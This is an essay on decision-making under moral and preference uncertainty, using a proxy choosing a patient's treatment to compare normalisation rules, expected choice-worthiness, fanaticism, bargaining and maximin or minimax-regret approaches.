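A normalisation is a rule that fixes the unit of each candidate utility function. The oldest, range normalisation, gives the best available option 1 and the worst 0. Under u1, surgery then scores 1, the drug 0.714 and rest 0. Under u2, surgery scores 0, the drug 0.667 and rest 1. The drug has the highest expected utility, 0.695, against 0.6 for surgery and 0.4 for rest. Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral theories as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories.

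Variance normalisation gives both utility functions the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 8.67 under u1 and 1.56 under u2. Multiplying a column by some number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so we multiply u2 by √(8.67/1.56), or about 2.36. With u2 rescaled this way, the drug again ranks first.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such rules by their "principle of equal say", which holds that equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions. They use it to reject two other rules. Amartya Sen suggested one, which equalises the distance from the worst option to the average, and Andrew Sepielli suggested the other, which equalises the distance from the average to the best. For example, one theory might give nine options a value of 10 and one option 0, while its mirror image gives nine options 0 and one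 option 10. The best option is 1 above the average in the first theory and 9 above it in the second. Sepielli's rule would therefore count the same gap of 10 nine times as heavily in the first theory as in the second, and Sen's rule would do the reverse, though the theories differ only in direction.

Range normalisation handles mirror images correctly but has trouble with extreme options. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. The range rule equates the wrongness of the lie on the absolutist theory with the whole range of value on the utilitarian one. If her family has four members and each life saved counts as one happy life, the lie gains only 4 out of 20 billion units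 of the utilitarian range, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation reduces this effect. If one theory puts half of all options at each extreme, its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is half its range. If a second theory puts 98 out of 100 options close to the middle and one at each extreme, its standard deviation is only about 7% of its range. Equalising the variances instead of the ranges therefore magnifies differences within the second theory about sevenfold relative to those within the first. How much this helps Sophie depends on how rare the extreme options are.

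Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. In one, they note that a uniform theory, which rates all options equally, could never influence a decision, so they measure another theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. Treat u1 as the point (10, 8, 3) in three-dimensional space. The nearest uniform point is (7, 7, 7), at a distance of √26, or 5.10. The corresponding distance for u2 is 2.16, and multiplying u2 by 2.36 makes the two distances equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this method always equalises the variances. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the range rule, and if it means the sum of the changes, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that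 this choice isn't obviously correct.

Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote would change an election. Suppose the probability of a theory rises by a tiny amount, and nothing is known about how the remaining probability is divided. The chance that this switches the decision from one option to another is proportional to the difference between the two options on that theory. The gain from the switch, measured by the same theory, is also proportional to that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, and its average over pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Someone who cared only about the chance of changing the decision would equalise the average difference between options instead of the variance.

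Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments support. But both arguments assume that theories should have equal say, which can be questioned. Theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and if little is at stake according to a theory, the scale should presumably reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The objection is strong in the patient's case. Suppose a patient with u2 would be easy-going and not mind any of the treatments much. Equalising the variances would make these mild preferences count as much as a passionate wish to live. The proxy's uncertainty about u2 would not justify this, because the probability of 0.4 already accounts for it.

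### Options that nobody would choose

If we add an experimental operation worth 10 under u1 and −20 under u2, nobody would choose it, because ordinary surgery is just as good under u1 and much better under u2. Yet adding it increases the range of u2 from 3 to 23, which reduces the multiplier from 2.33 to 0.30. Ordinary surgery now beats the drug by 0.948 to 0.811.

The variance rule does no better here, and neither do the others.

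| What the rule equalises | Multiplier with three treatments | Multiplier with the operation added |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| Variance | 2.36 | 0.30 |
| Best minus average | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| Average minus worst | 2.40 | 0.29 |
| Average difference between options | 2.33 | 0.32 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.33 | 0.36 |

All six rules choose the drug from the original three treatments, but surgery when the fourth is added. Rest also changes which treatment wins, even though it comes last. If surgery and the drug were the only treatments, the gap between them would be 2 under both candidates, the multiplier would be 1, and surgery would win. When rest is also available, the drug wins. These rules violate a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that whether one option beats another shouldn't depend on a third. Armstrong notes that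 no way of normalising and adding utility functions satisfies this condition unless a single function determines every decision.

One response is to use the same scale for every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow rules, which use only the options in the current decision, from broad rules, which use the average range or variance over all the decisions a person might face. Suppose every decision involved the same three treatments and one in a thousand also included the experimental operation. The average range of u2 would be 3.02, the multiplier would stay at 2.32, and the drug would rank first with or without the operation.

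Narrow rules can also send a person round in circles. Consider three theories with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every narrow rule gives each theory the same gap between them, so the option favored by the more probable theories wins. The pairwise choices here form a cycle, because Y beats X with a total probability of 0.7, Z beats Y with 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6. A narrow rule also can't allow one decision to matter more than another. Whether to tell a small lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a follower of Kant, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same stakes in every decision.

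Broad rules avoid these problems, but to use one, a person needs to know roughly where an option falls among all the options that could ever come up, and how likely each of those is to come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these probabilities from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the beliefs held before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift with everything the person learns. Two proxies with the same posterior over u1 and u2 could still choose different treatments because they started with different expectations about which medical decisions people face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their rule may be hard to use, since they want to say what makes a choice correct rather than give people a procedure to follow.

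Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, compares the rules on further tests and finds no clear winner. One test requires that adding identical copies of an option leave the result unchanged. Variance normalisation fails this test. If the proxy counts twenty equally good surgeons and twenty identical brands of the drug as separate options, the multiplier falls from 2.36 to 1.31 and surgery wins. The range rule passes. The proxy could repair the variance rule by dividing an option's weight among its copies, but would then have to decide what counts as a copy.

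Irrelevant details about the world should make no difference either. Armstrong applies the rules to plans that cover every situation that might arise. Suppose a doctor is equally likely to face either of two unrelated decisions, one of which matters only under u1 and the other only under u2. The forms for the u1 decision may be printed in blue or black ink, and the doctor can plan separately for each colour. Many of the new plans combine a good choice for one colour with a bad choice for the other, so their expected utilities under u1 lie closer to the average. If the two colours are equally likely, the variance under u1 halves and the variance rule multiplies u1 by 1.41. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend averaging the variances found within separate decisions, which avoids this problem.

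The range rule fails two of Armstrong's tests, independence of irrelevant alternatives and immunity to lying, but so does every other rule. A rule fails the lying test if entering a false utility function in place of the true one can sometimes lead to a result that is better by the true one's standard. The range rule passes all the other tests, which surprised Armstrong, who had thought it the crudest of the rules. Armstrong finds the gap between the average and the best option more meaningful, since an agent's job is to improve on acting at random, but the rule based on that gap fails the mirror-image test. Sophie's case counts more against the range rule than Armstrong's tests count for it, because the rule can still let a theory she almost certainly rejects determine whether her family lives.

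### Finding something the candidates share

None of these rules depends on the content of the candidate utility functions. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that some moral theories share enough principles to be compared precisely. For example, two theories might agree about the value of human welfare and differ only about how much animals count, in which case human welfare would provide a common unit. Tarsney grants that very different theories may not be comparable, but denies that this is a general objection to hedging between theories.

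Two candidates may both value more than one of the same things, and the choice of which one to equate can change the decision. Suppose an extra year of life is worth 5 units under u1 and 0.5 under u2, while a month without pain is worth 1 unit under u1 and 2 under u2. If the proxy assumes that a year of life matters equally under both candidates, u2 is multiplied by 10 and rest wins. If it assumes that a month without pain matters equally, u2 is multiplied by 0.5 and surgery wins. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and the patient's choices can't provide evidence for one over the other.

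Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the same problem with average and total utilitarianism. If the two theories are scaled to match for worlds with one inhabitant, then making eight billion people one unit better off is worth eight billion units on the total view and one unit on the average view. Total utilitarianism would then determine the answer to almost every question about population, even for someone who thought it very unlikely to be true. If the theories are instead scaled to match for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism would determine the answers.

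Even an obvious common unit can lead to strange results. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural unit is the value of a life, on which the two views agree. Lying is then as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should not lie even to save billions of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see cases like this as a possible reason to replace the natural scale with one based on variance. But the natural scale may be right, and the mistake may be averaging over such improbable theories.

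Jennifer Carr has proposed avoiding comparisons between theories by spreading credence over hypotheses about how valuable each option really is, without asking which theory each hypothesis belongs to. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that this leaves the original difficulty in place. Someone who can't decide whether to eat fish might find two value functions, one on Peter Singer's blog and the other in a lost manuscript by W. D. Ross. This reader needn't think about theories, but still has no reason to believe that Singer and Ross used the same unit.

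Aboodi thinks that Carr's proposal can work when one person constructs all the hypotheses. In Aboodi's example, a woman named Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish and has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering matters. She first assumes that it hardly matters, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, because she would miss a meal she craves. She then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, but keeps the badness of missing the meal fixed. Avoiding the fish is still −1, but eating it is now −6. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, avoiding averages −1 and eating −2.5, so she should avoid the fish. The −6 could be quite inaccurate without changing this conclusion, since any value below −3 would lead to it.

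The origin of u1 and u2 therefore matters for the proxy. If the patient's sister and doctor each rated the treatments out of ten, the proxy cannot assume that a point on the sister's scale is worth the same as a point on the doctor's. A proxy who built both functions from personal knowledge of the patient, and deliberately gave something the same value in both, is in Inti's position. But that proxy would still need a reason to hold fixed the value of a year of life, for example, rather than the value of a month without pain.

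### Rough comparisons

The proxy may not need an exact multiplier. Pivato observes that people can make crude comparisons with confidence. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off. If both families live in similar comfort, it may be impossible to tell who is better off. People also compare their present selves with past selves who had different personalities and tastes, as when someone remembers being happier at university than at school. Pivato represents such judgements as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of situations and leaves others unranked. Even very weak comparisons can rule out many policies that would remain acceptable if one person's wellbeing could never be compared with another's.

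The proxy could likewise use a range of multipliers. If any multiplier between 2 and 6 seems defensible, the drug is the best option throughout the range, and the proxy doesn't need a more precise figure. If the range runs from 1 to 5, the proxy can rule out rest, but surgery is best at the lower end and the drug at the upper end.

The result of averaging over the multipliers depends on which utility function is rescaled. Suppose the proxy has no way to choose between pain and years of life as the common unit, and so thinks multipliers of 0.5 and 10 for u2 equally likely. The average is 5.25, and the drug wins. If the proxy instead keeps the numbers for u2 and rescales u1, the multiplier is 2 or 0.1, the average is 1.05, and surgery wins. Averaging over scales itself requires a common scale, so giving a range of multipliers is more honest than giving a single average.

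Pivato allows two readings of an incomplete comparison, and what the proxy can do with a range depends on which is correct. The first is that a complete ranking exists but nobody knows it. The proxy could then look for evidence of how strongly the patient felt about things, and narrow the range from 1 to 5 enough to show whether surgery or the drug has the higher average. The second is that some comparisons have no answer. In that case no evidence could establish which average is higher, and the proxy would have to choose on other grounds.

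## When is it right to average over the candidates?

Suppose the proxy has found a common scale, so that one unit of u1 is worth one unit of u2. The original averages of 6 for surgery, 5.6 for the drug and 3 for rest then hold, and surgery comes first. If p is the probability of u1, surgery scores 10p and the drug scores 8p + 2(1 − p), so surgery beats the drug only when p is above 0.5. The drug is best when p is between 1/6 and 0.5, and rest is best when p is below 1/6. The proxy started at p = 0.5, where surgery and the drug tie at 5, so the one remembered choice is what puts surgery ahead.

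### Why the spread of the posterior drops out

For each option a, the proxy computes

EEU(a) = 0.6·u1(a) + 0.4·u2(a)

The weights are the same for every option, so the right-hand side is itself a utility function, the posterior mean. Someone certain that this function was correct would give every option the same score as the proxy does and make the same choice. With more candidates, the sum has more terms. The result also holds for gambles, as long as the outcome of a treatment is independent of which candidate is correct, because averaging over outcomes and then over candidates gives the same number as averaging in the opposite order.

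The amount of disagreement between the candidates therefore makes no difference. A second proxy might be evenly split between two very different patients. For one, surgery, the drug and rest are worth 16, 5.6 and −7; for the other, they are worth −4, 5.6 and 13. The averages are again 6, 5.6 and 3, so this proxy should also choose surgery, despite an even chance that it is 17 units worse than rest.

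The spread among the candidates would matter if the proxy could learn something before choosing, because information is worth more when it could prevent a bigger mistake. But if there is nothing left to learn, someone who averages has no reason to be careful just because the candidates disagree.

### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximising expected choice-worthiness. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat other kinds of uncertainty. We use the same decision theory whether we are uncertain about biology or the weather, so it would be odd if moral uncertainty needed a different one.

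MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is true, even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to $1 for the bet. They also describe a woman who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person and isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

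Averaging also accounts for how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord imagine a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The doctor thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

| Option | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
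| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is like prescribing the safe drug in Jill's case, because it is certainly not the best option but each alternative risks a far worse outcome. If we only choose options that are best according to some theory, we will never split the vial.

### Is moral uncertainty relevant at all?

Some philosophers reject the analogy. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes a father, Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, Bob is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, averaging implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

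The case supports a more general argument. If people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a vicious moral view ought to act on it, and would be blameless for doing so. Harman denies that holding a false moral view is an excuse, and concludes that moral beliefs are usually irrelevant to what a person ought to do. Factual beliefs remain relevant. For example, a police officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets at a shooting range should not shoot. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, makes the same distinction, on the grounds that people can in principle work out the moral facts but may have no way of finding out the other facts.

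*How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* answers Harman by replacing the person's own confidence with the probability that the evidence supports. A few speeches are poor evidence that women shouldn't drive, so Bob's 10% would carry little weight. This answer would not work for someone whose evidence really did favour a vicious view. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends hedging as a requirement of rationality, which depends on what a person believes is worth choosing. Harman's argument concerns blame, and a person might act rationally on beliefs that others could still blame them for holding.

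Brian Weatherson objects on different grounds that people who hedge care about doing right as such, and that this is a bad motive. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both claims and adds that the quality of someone's motives would not show whether the norm they follow is true. Weatherson also gives an example about self-interest. He argues that a man who is fairly sure that looking at art would do him no good makes no mistake in walking past a gallery, even if he gives some credence to the idea that beauty is good for him. MacAskill and Ord reply that a visit would use up his time. They think that if he had two equally quick routes home, he should take the one that passes great architecture.

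The proxy, who is unsure only about the patient's wishes, is in the position of the police officer rather than of Bob.

### Acting on the most probable candidate

Someone who accepts that moral uncertainty matters could still avoid averaging by acting on the theory they find most probable. This rule, My Favourite Theory, needs no common scale, but its results depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the proxy realises that the patient might want a long life either to see the grandchildren grow up or to finish a book. This splits u1 into two versions, each with a probability of 0.3 and the same utilities as the other for all three treatments. The most probable candidate is then u2, at 0.4, so under this rule the proxy should switch from surgery to rest, even though the averages have not changed.

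Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of a woman who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more than benefits to the better off, but is unsure how much more. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 formulas, which disagree in a few rare cases, and 2% to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and under the rule she should follow it even when she is 98% sure that it gives the wrong answer.

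She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. That repairs her case but allows the same kind of cycle as narrow normalisation rules. MacAskill and Ord illustrate the cost with three theories of nearly equal probability:

| Option | T1 (0.33) | T2 (0.33) | T3 (0.34) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

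Someone who follows the majority of theories will swap A for B if they can, because B is better on two of the three. For the same reason, they will then swap B for C, and C for A′. They end up with A′, which is worse than A on every theory, whereas someone who averages would have kept A.

Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. If surgery were barely better than the drug under u1 but catastrophic under u2, a proxy following either rule would still choose surgery when u1 had a probability of 0.6.

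### Improbable theories with enormous stakes

Sensitivity to stakes has a price, which is that a theory hardly anyone believes can determine the choice. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives this example:

| Option | Moderate theory (0.99999) | Extreme theory (0.00001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Y | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

Someone who averages must choose Y while being 99.999% sure that X is better. Infinite stakes are a worse problem, because if one theory makes an option infinitely good and another makes it infinitely bad, and both theories have nonzero probability, the average is undefined. MacAskill and Ord think this would be true of every real option, so that no one could ever use the rule to make a choice.

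Their main reply is that the same problem arises when we are uncertain about facts. A stranger who promises astronomical rewards in return for your wallet is almost certainly lying, but a large enough promise makes the expected value of handing over the wallet enormous. They argue that whatever solves that problem will also solve the moral one. Baker examines the likely solutions and doubts that they carry over.

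One way to stop an extreme theory from dominating the average is to build a ceiling on value into every theory. But total utilitarianism has no ceiling, since every additional happy life adds as much value as the last, and a person who is unsure about utilitarianism can't rewrite it. Another way is to leave the theories as they are and apply the ceiling afterwards, by converting each value x into 100·tanh(x/100), which can never exceed 100. The million in the table becomes 100, Y's average drops to about 5, and X wins. But the ceiling also hides differences that ought to count. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with a probability of 0.49, a second is worth 10,000 on a theory with a probability of 0.51, and each is worth nothing on the other theory. After conversion both large numbers become 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake in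 the first. Anyone unsure about morality should presumably also be unsure whether to apply a ceiling, and weighing the methods with and without one by their stakes would let the extreme theory dominate again.

A third proposal is to disregard whatever we know to be false. We may know that the stranger is lying, but Baker doubts we know that every absolute moral prohibition is mistaken, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have believed in some.

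That leaves normalisation, which caps theories' influence so that equally probable ones count equally. Baker objects that it works by removing the sensitivity to stakes that made averaging attractive. Someone might be evenly split between Peter Singer's view that the affluent must give away much of what they have and Dudeism, a joke religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Singer's view should surely have more influence on what they do with their money, but normalisation gives the two equal influence.

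MacAskill and Ord also point out that the common scale is uncertain. For example, a man who could save ten lives by telling a lie might give 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. If a life matters equally on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist one. If a lie matters equally on both, the utilitarian gain is worth 99 lies. He should then tell the lie if his credence in utilitarianism on this second scale is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This gives the intuitive answer in his case, but only because another set of infinite stakes outweighs the first.

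The problem is milder for the proxy, because one patient can gain or lose only so much, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose there is a probability of 0.001 that the patient has a religious conviction under which surgery is worth −10,000 and the drug 0. Surgery's average falls from 6 to about −4, and the drug now has the higher average. The drug would still come out ahead if surgery were worth anything below about −400 under that conviction. Avoiding surgery seems reasonable if the patient really could lose that much, but the proxy's choice now depends on a number that the proxy has more or less made up.

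Averaging can be demanding even when no theory is extreme. MacAskill and Ord estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400. They guess that failing to give this sum, if Singer is right that people must give it, is 10 to 100 times as serious as giving it needlessly if he is wrong. By their estimate, averaging implies that a person with 10% credence in Singer's view should give, while one with less than 1% may keep the money.

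### Theories that only rank, or only forbid

Averaging requires numbers, which many moral views don't provide. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid theft and adultery without stating how much worse one is than the other. For theories that at least rank the options, MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, with theories as the voters. An option gets 1 point for coming last under a theory, 2 for coming next to last, and so on. These points are then multiplied by the theory's probability.

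The change can alter the decision. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, considers a government choosing how to respond to a pandemic, with these illustrative values:

| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2.3 |
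| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 2.0 |

A full lockdown has the highest average, mainly because it scores much higher than the other options under the social-justice theory. The Borda count ignores the size of that lead, and the partial lockdown wins because it never comes last.

Van de Poel thinks neither number would be enough for a public decision. A government that closes schools owes people a justification based on moral reasons, and having the highest weighted score is not a moral reason. He would rather decision-makers adjust their principles and their judgements about the case until these fit together, with moral uncertainty as one consideration among several. That is reasonable for governments, which have to persuade people who disagree with them, but it helps a proxy less if she has already reflected and is still 60% sure of one view and 40% sure of another.

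### Caution about value itself

A proxy might accept all the numbers and still think it reckless to choose surgery, which is worth nothing under u2. The philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory permits this caution. It starts with an option's worst value and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the improvement's probability. A cautious person might square the probability. Surgery then scores 0 + 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, rest scores 3, and the drug scores highest, at 2 + 0.6² × 6 = 4.16.

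MacAskill and Ord don't object to this, as long as factual risks are weighed the same way as moral ones. But weighing risks this way doesn't prevent fanaticism. Baker points out that sufficiently large stakes can still dominate the decision unless their small probability is reduced to zero.

It is less clear what should determine how cautious to be. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, show that ordinary averaging is one of four natural rules that use expected values, and that these rules differ in their attitudes to risk. Averaging preserves each theory's attitude to factual risk but is neutral about the risk of having the wrong theory. Suppose every theory someone takes seriously implies that a fifty-fifty gamble between values of 10 and 0 is only as good as a sure 4. This person can choose an option worth 4.5 whichever theory is true, or one worth 10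 or 0 with equal probability, depending on which theory is true. Averaging gives the second option a value of 5 and selects it, although all the theories share an attitude to risk that would favour the sure 4.5. A summary by the Paris School of Economics notes that averaging can fail to be risk-averse even when we are certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse.

Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend the "impartial value theory", under which the attitude to both kinds of risk comes from the competing valuations. In the published version (Dietrich and Jabarian 2021), they also distinguish averaging before the facts are known from averaging afterwards, and show that the two can lead to different decisions.

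This objection is weaker when the numbers come from preferences over gambles, as in the patient's case, because those numbers already reflect any dislike of risk the patient has. A proxy who adds further caution needs another reason for it, such as Bovens's view about choosing for someone else.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

Averaging tends to give all the money to one option. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the better use of a dollar is worth 5 and the worse use 1 on both theories, a dollar's average value is 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens, so averaging favors giving every dollar to deworming. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think that many people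 would rather split the money 60 to 40. They note that some philanthropists with billions of dollars to give appear to do something similar.

A proportional split can go badly wrong. If one theory favours paying for fertility treatment and another favours contraception, the two halves of the donation cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the money in proportion to the theory's probability and can make deals with the others. If both representatives see some value in malaria nets, they will agree to spend everything on those. When several deals are possible, the model selects the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

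A treatment can't be divided like a donation, so if the representatives make no deal, a lottery decides which of them chooses. The representative of u1 has a 0.6 chance of choosing surgery, and the representative of u2 has a 0.4 chance of choosing rest. The lottery is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 under u1 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under u2. The drug is worth 8 under u1 and 2 under u2, so both representatives gain 0.8 by agreeing on it, and no other agreement gives a higher product of their gains. The proxy should therefore choose the drug, although surgery has the higher average.

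Multiplying u2 by a million would multiply one of the gains by a million and leave the best deal unchanged. The proxy would therefore not need a common scale, and a fanatical theory could not dominate the decision, however high its stakes. But the drug would win even if a patient with u2 hardly cared which treatment they got. Baker's complaint about normalisation applies here too, at least within a single decision.

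Bargaining can also fail to produce a deal, as when one theory requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others and a more probable theory forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider leaving such a choice to the lottery, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take the option most likely to win the lottery.

The results of bargaining can also depend on how one groups decisions. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she considers the decisions together, the theories' representatives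 can trade, so she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk. If she considers them one at a time, neither representative has anything to offer, and each choice comes down to a coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that she should bundle together all the decisions she is able to make now, though they admit that the details depend on what "able" means. Averaging avoids the question when the values of separate decisions add up, because the best combination then consists of the best choice in each.

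### Averaging desires instead of values

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the averaging but changes what goes into it. Instead of asking how much value a theory gives an option, the decision-maker asks how much they would want that option if the theory were true:

ED(A) = d(A | T₁)·P(T₁) + d(A | T₂)·P(T₂) + …

Here d(A | T) is how strongly the person desires A on the supposition that T is true. Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who is 40% confident in an impartial theory on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to family is worth 10. On the other theory, the charity is worth 40 and family 60. Averaging these values favors the charity, 424 to 40. But perhaps, even supposing the impartial theory to be true, the winner would want to give to the charity only slightly more than to family,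 say 60 against 50. If the desires supposing the other theory are 20 for the charity and 60 for family, averaging the desires favors family, 56 to 36.

Makins argues that there are no separate scales to reconcile, because all the desires belong to one person. The method also handles theories without numbers, because someone can suppose that lying is forbidden and still ask how much they would want to lie. An extreme theory can dominate the average only if the person would be extremely moved by it. Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires under different suppositions makes no sense. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

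A drawback of the rule is that it places no limit on how little someone may care about morality. Makins accepts this because the rule is meant to tell people how to pursue the ends they have, and others remain free to criticise those ends. The drawback is more serious for a proxy. A proxy who dreads hospitals might not want surgery for the patient even on the supposition that u1 is correct, and that dread should not affect the decision. The relevant desires are the patient's, so the proxy would have to ask how strongly the patient would want each treatment if a long life mattered most, and how strongly if comfort did. This raises the problem of a common scale again, though it may be solvable for a patient who has lived through both states of mind.

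## When is it better to guard against the worst candidate?

Averaging recommends surgery, although surgery is the worst of the three treatments if the patient cares most about comfort. A proxy who finds that hard to accept might prefer a treatment that is tolerable whichever candidate is correct. Several rules are designed to find such a treatment, but they recommend different ones.

### Worst values and largest regrets

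Maximin ranks options by their lowest value under any candidate. That value is 0 for surgery, 2 for the drug and 3 for rest, so maximin picks rest. Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best one available under the same candidate. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, apply it to software that acts for people whose utility functions it knows only in part. They define the regret of a decision d under a utility function u as

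R(d, u) = max u(d′) − u(d)

where the maximum is over all available decisions d′. The rule picks the decision whose largest regret across the feasible set is smallest.

| Option | Worst value | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **6** |
| Drug | 2 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 5.6 |
| Rest | **3** | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Maximin, minimax regret and averaging therefore choose three different treatments. Rest has the highest guaranteed value, but a patient whose utility function is u1 would lose 7 units by choosing it.

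Maximin also requires information that averaging does not. Adding 10 to every number in the u2 column doesn't change the patient's preferences, but the worst values become 10 for surgery, 8 for the drug and 3 for rest, so maximin now picks surgery. To use maximin, the proxy has to know whether a patient with u2 who has surgery is better or worse off than a patient with u1 who rests. Regrets are differences within a column, so adding the same number to the whole column doesn't change them.

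Both rules depend on the units of utility. If we multiply u2 by some number, minimax regret picks surgery when the multiplier is below 2/3, the drug when it is between 2/3 and 7, and rest when it is above 7. More strangely, maximin switches from rest to the drug when the multiplier is 10, because the worst values for surgery, the drug and rest are then 0, 8 and 3. Making comfort matter ten times as much moves maximin away from the most comfortable treatment, since the lowest values for the drug and rest now both come from u1.

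### An adversary who can change the posterior

Neither rule uses the posterior. If the probability of u1 rose to 0.99, surgery would have an average value of 9.9, but maximin would still choose rest. Other rules use the probabilities and give extra weight to bad results.

Conditional value at risk is an option's average utility over the share α of the posterior probability in which it does worst. If the proxy sets α to 0.5, the worst half for surgery consists of all of the 0.4 on u2 and 0.1 of the 0.6 on u1, so surgery scores (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2. The drug scores 3.2 and rest scores 3, so the drug ranks first.

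We can also imagine an adversary who changes the posterior, within limits, to make each option look as bad as possible. With α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the probability of any candidate. Raising u2's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers surgery's average to 2, as before. The rule ranges from averaging, when the adversary can't change the posterior at all, to maximin, when the changes have no limit.

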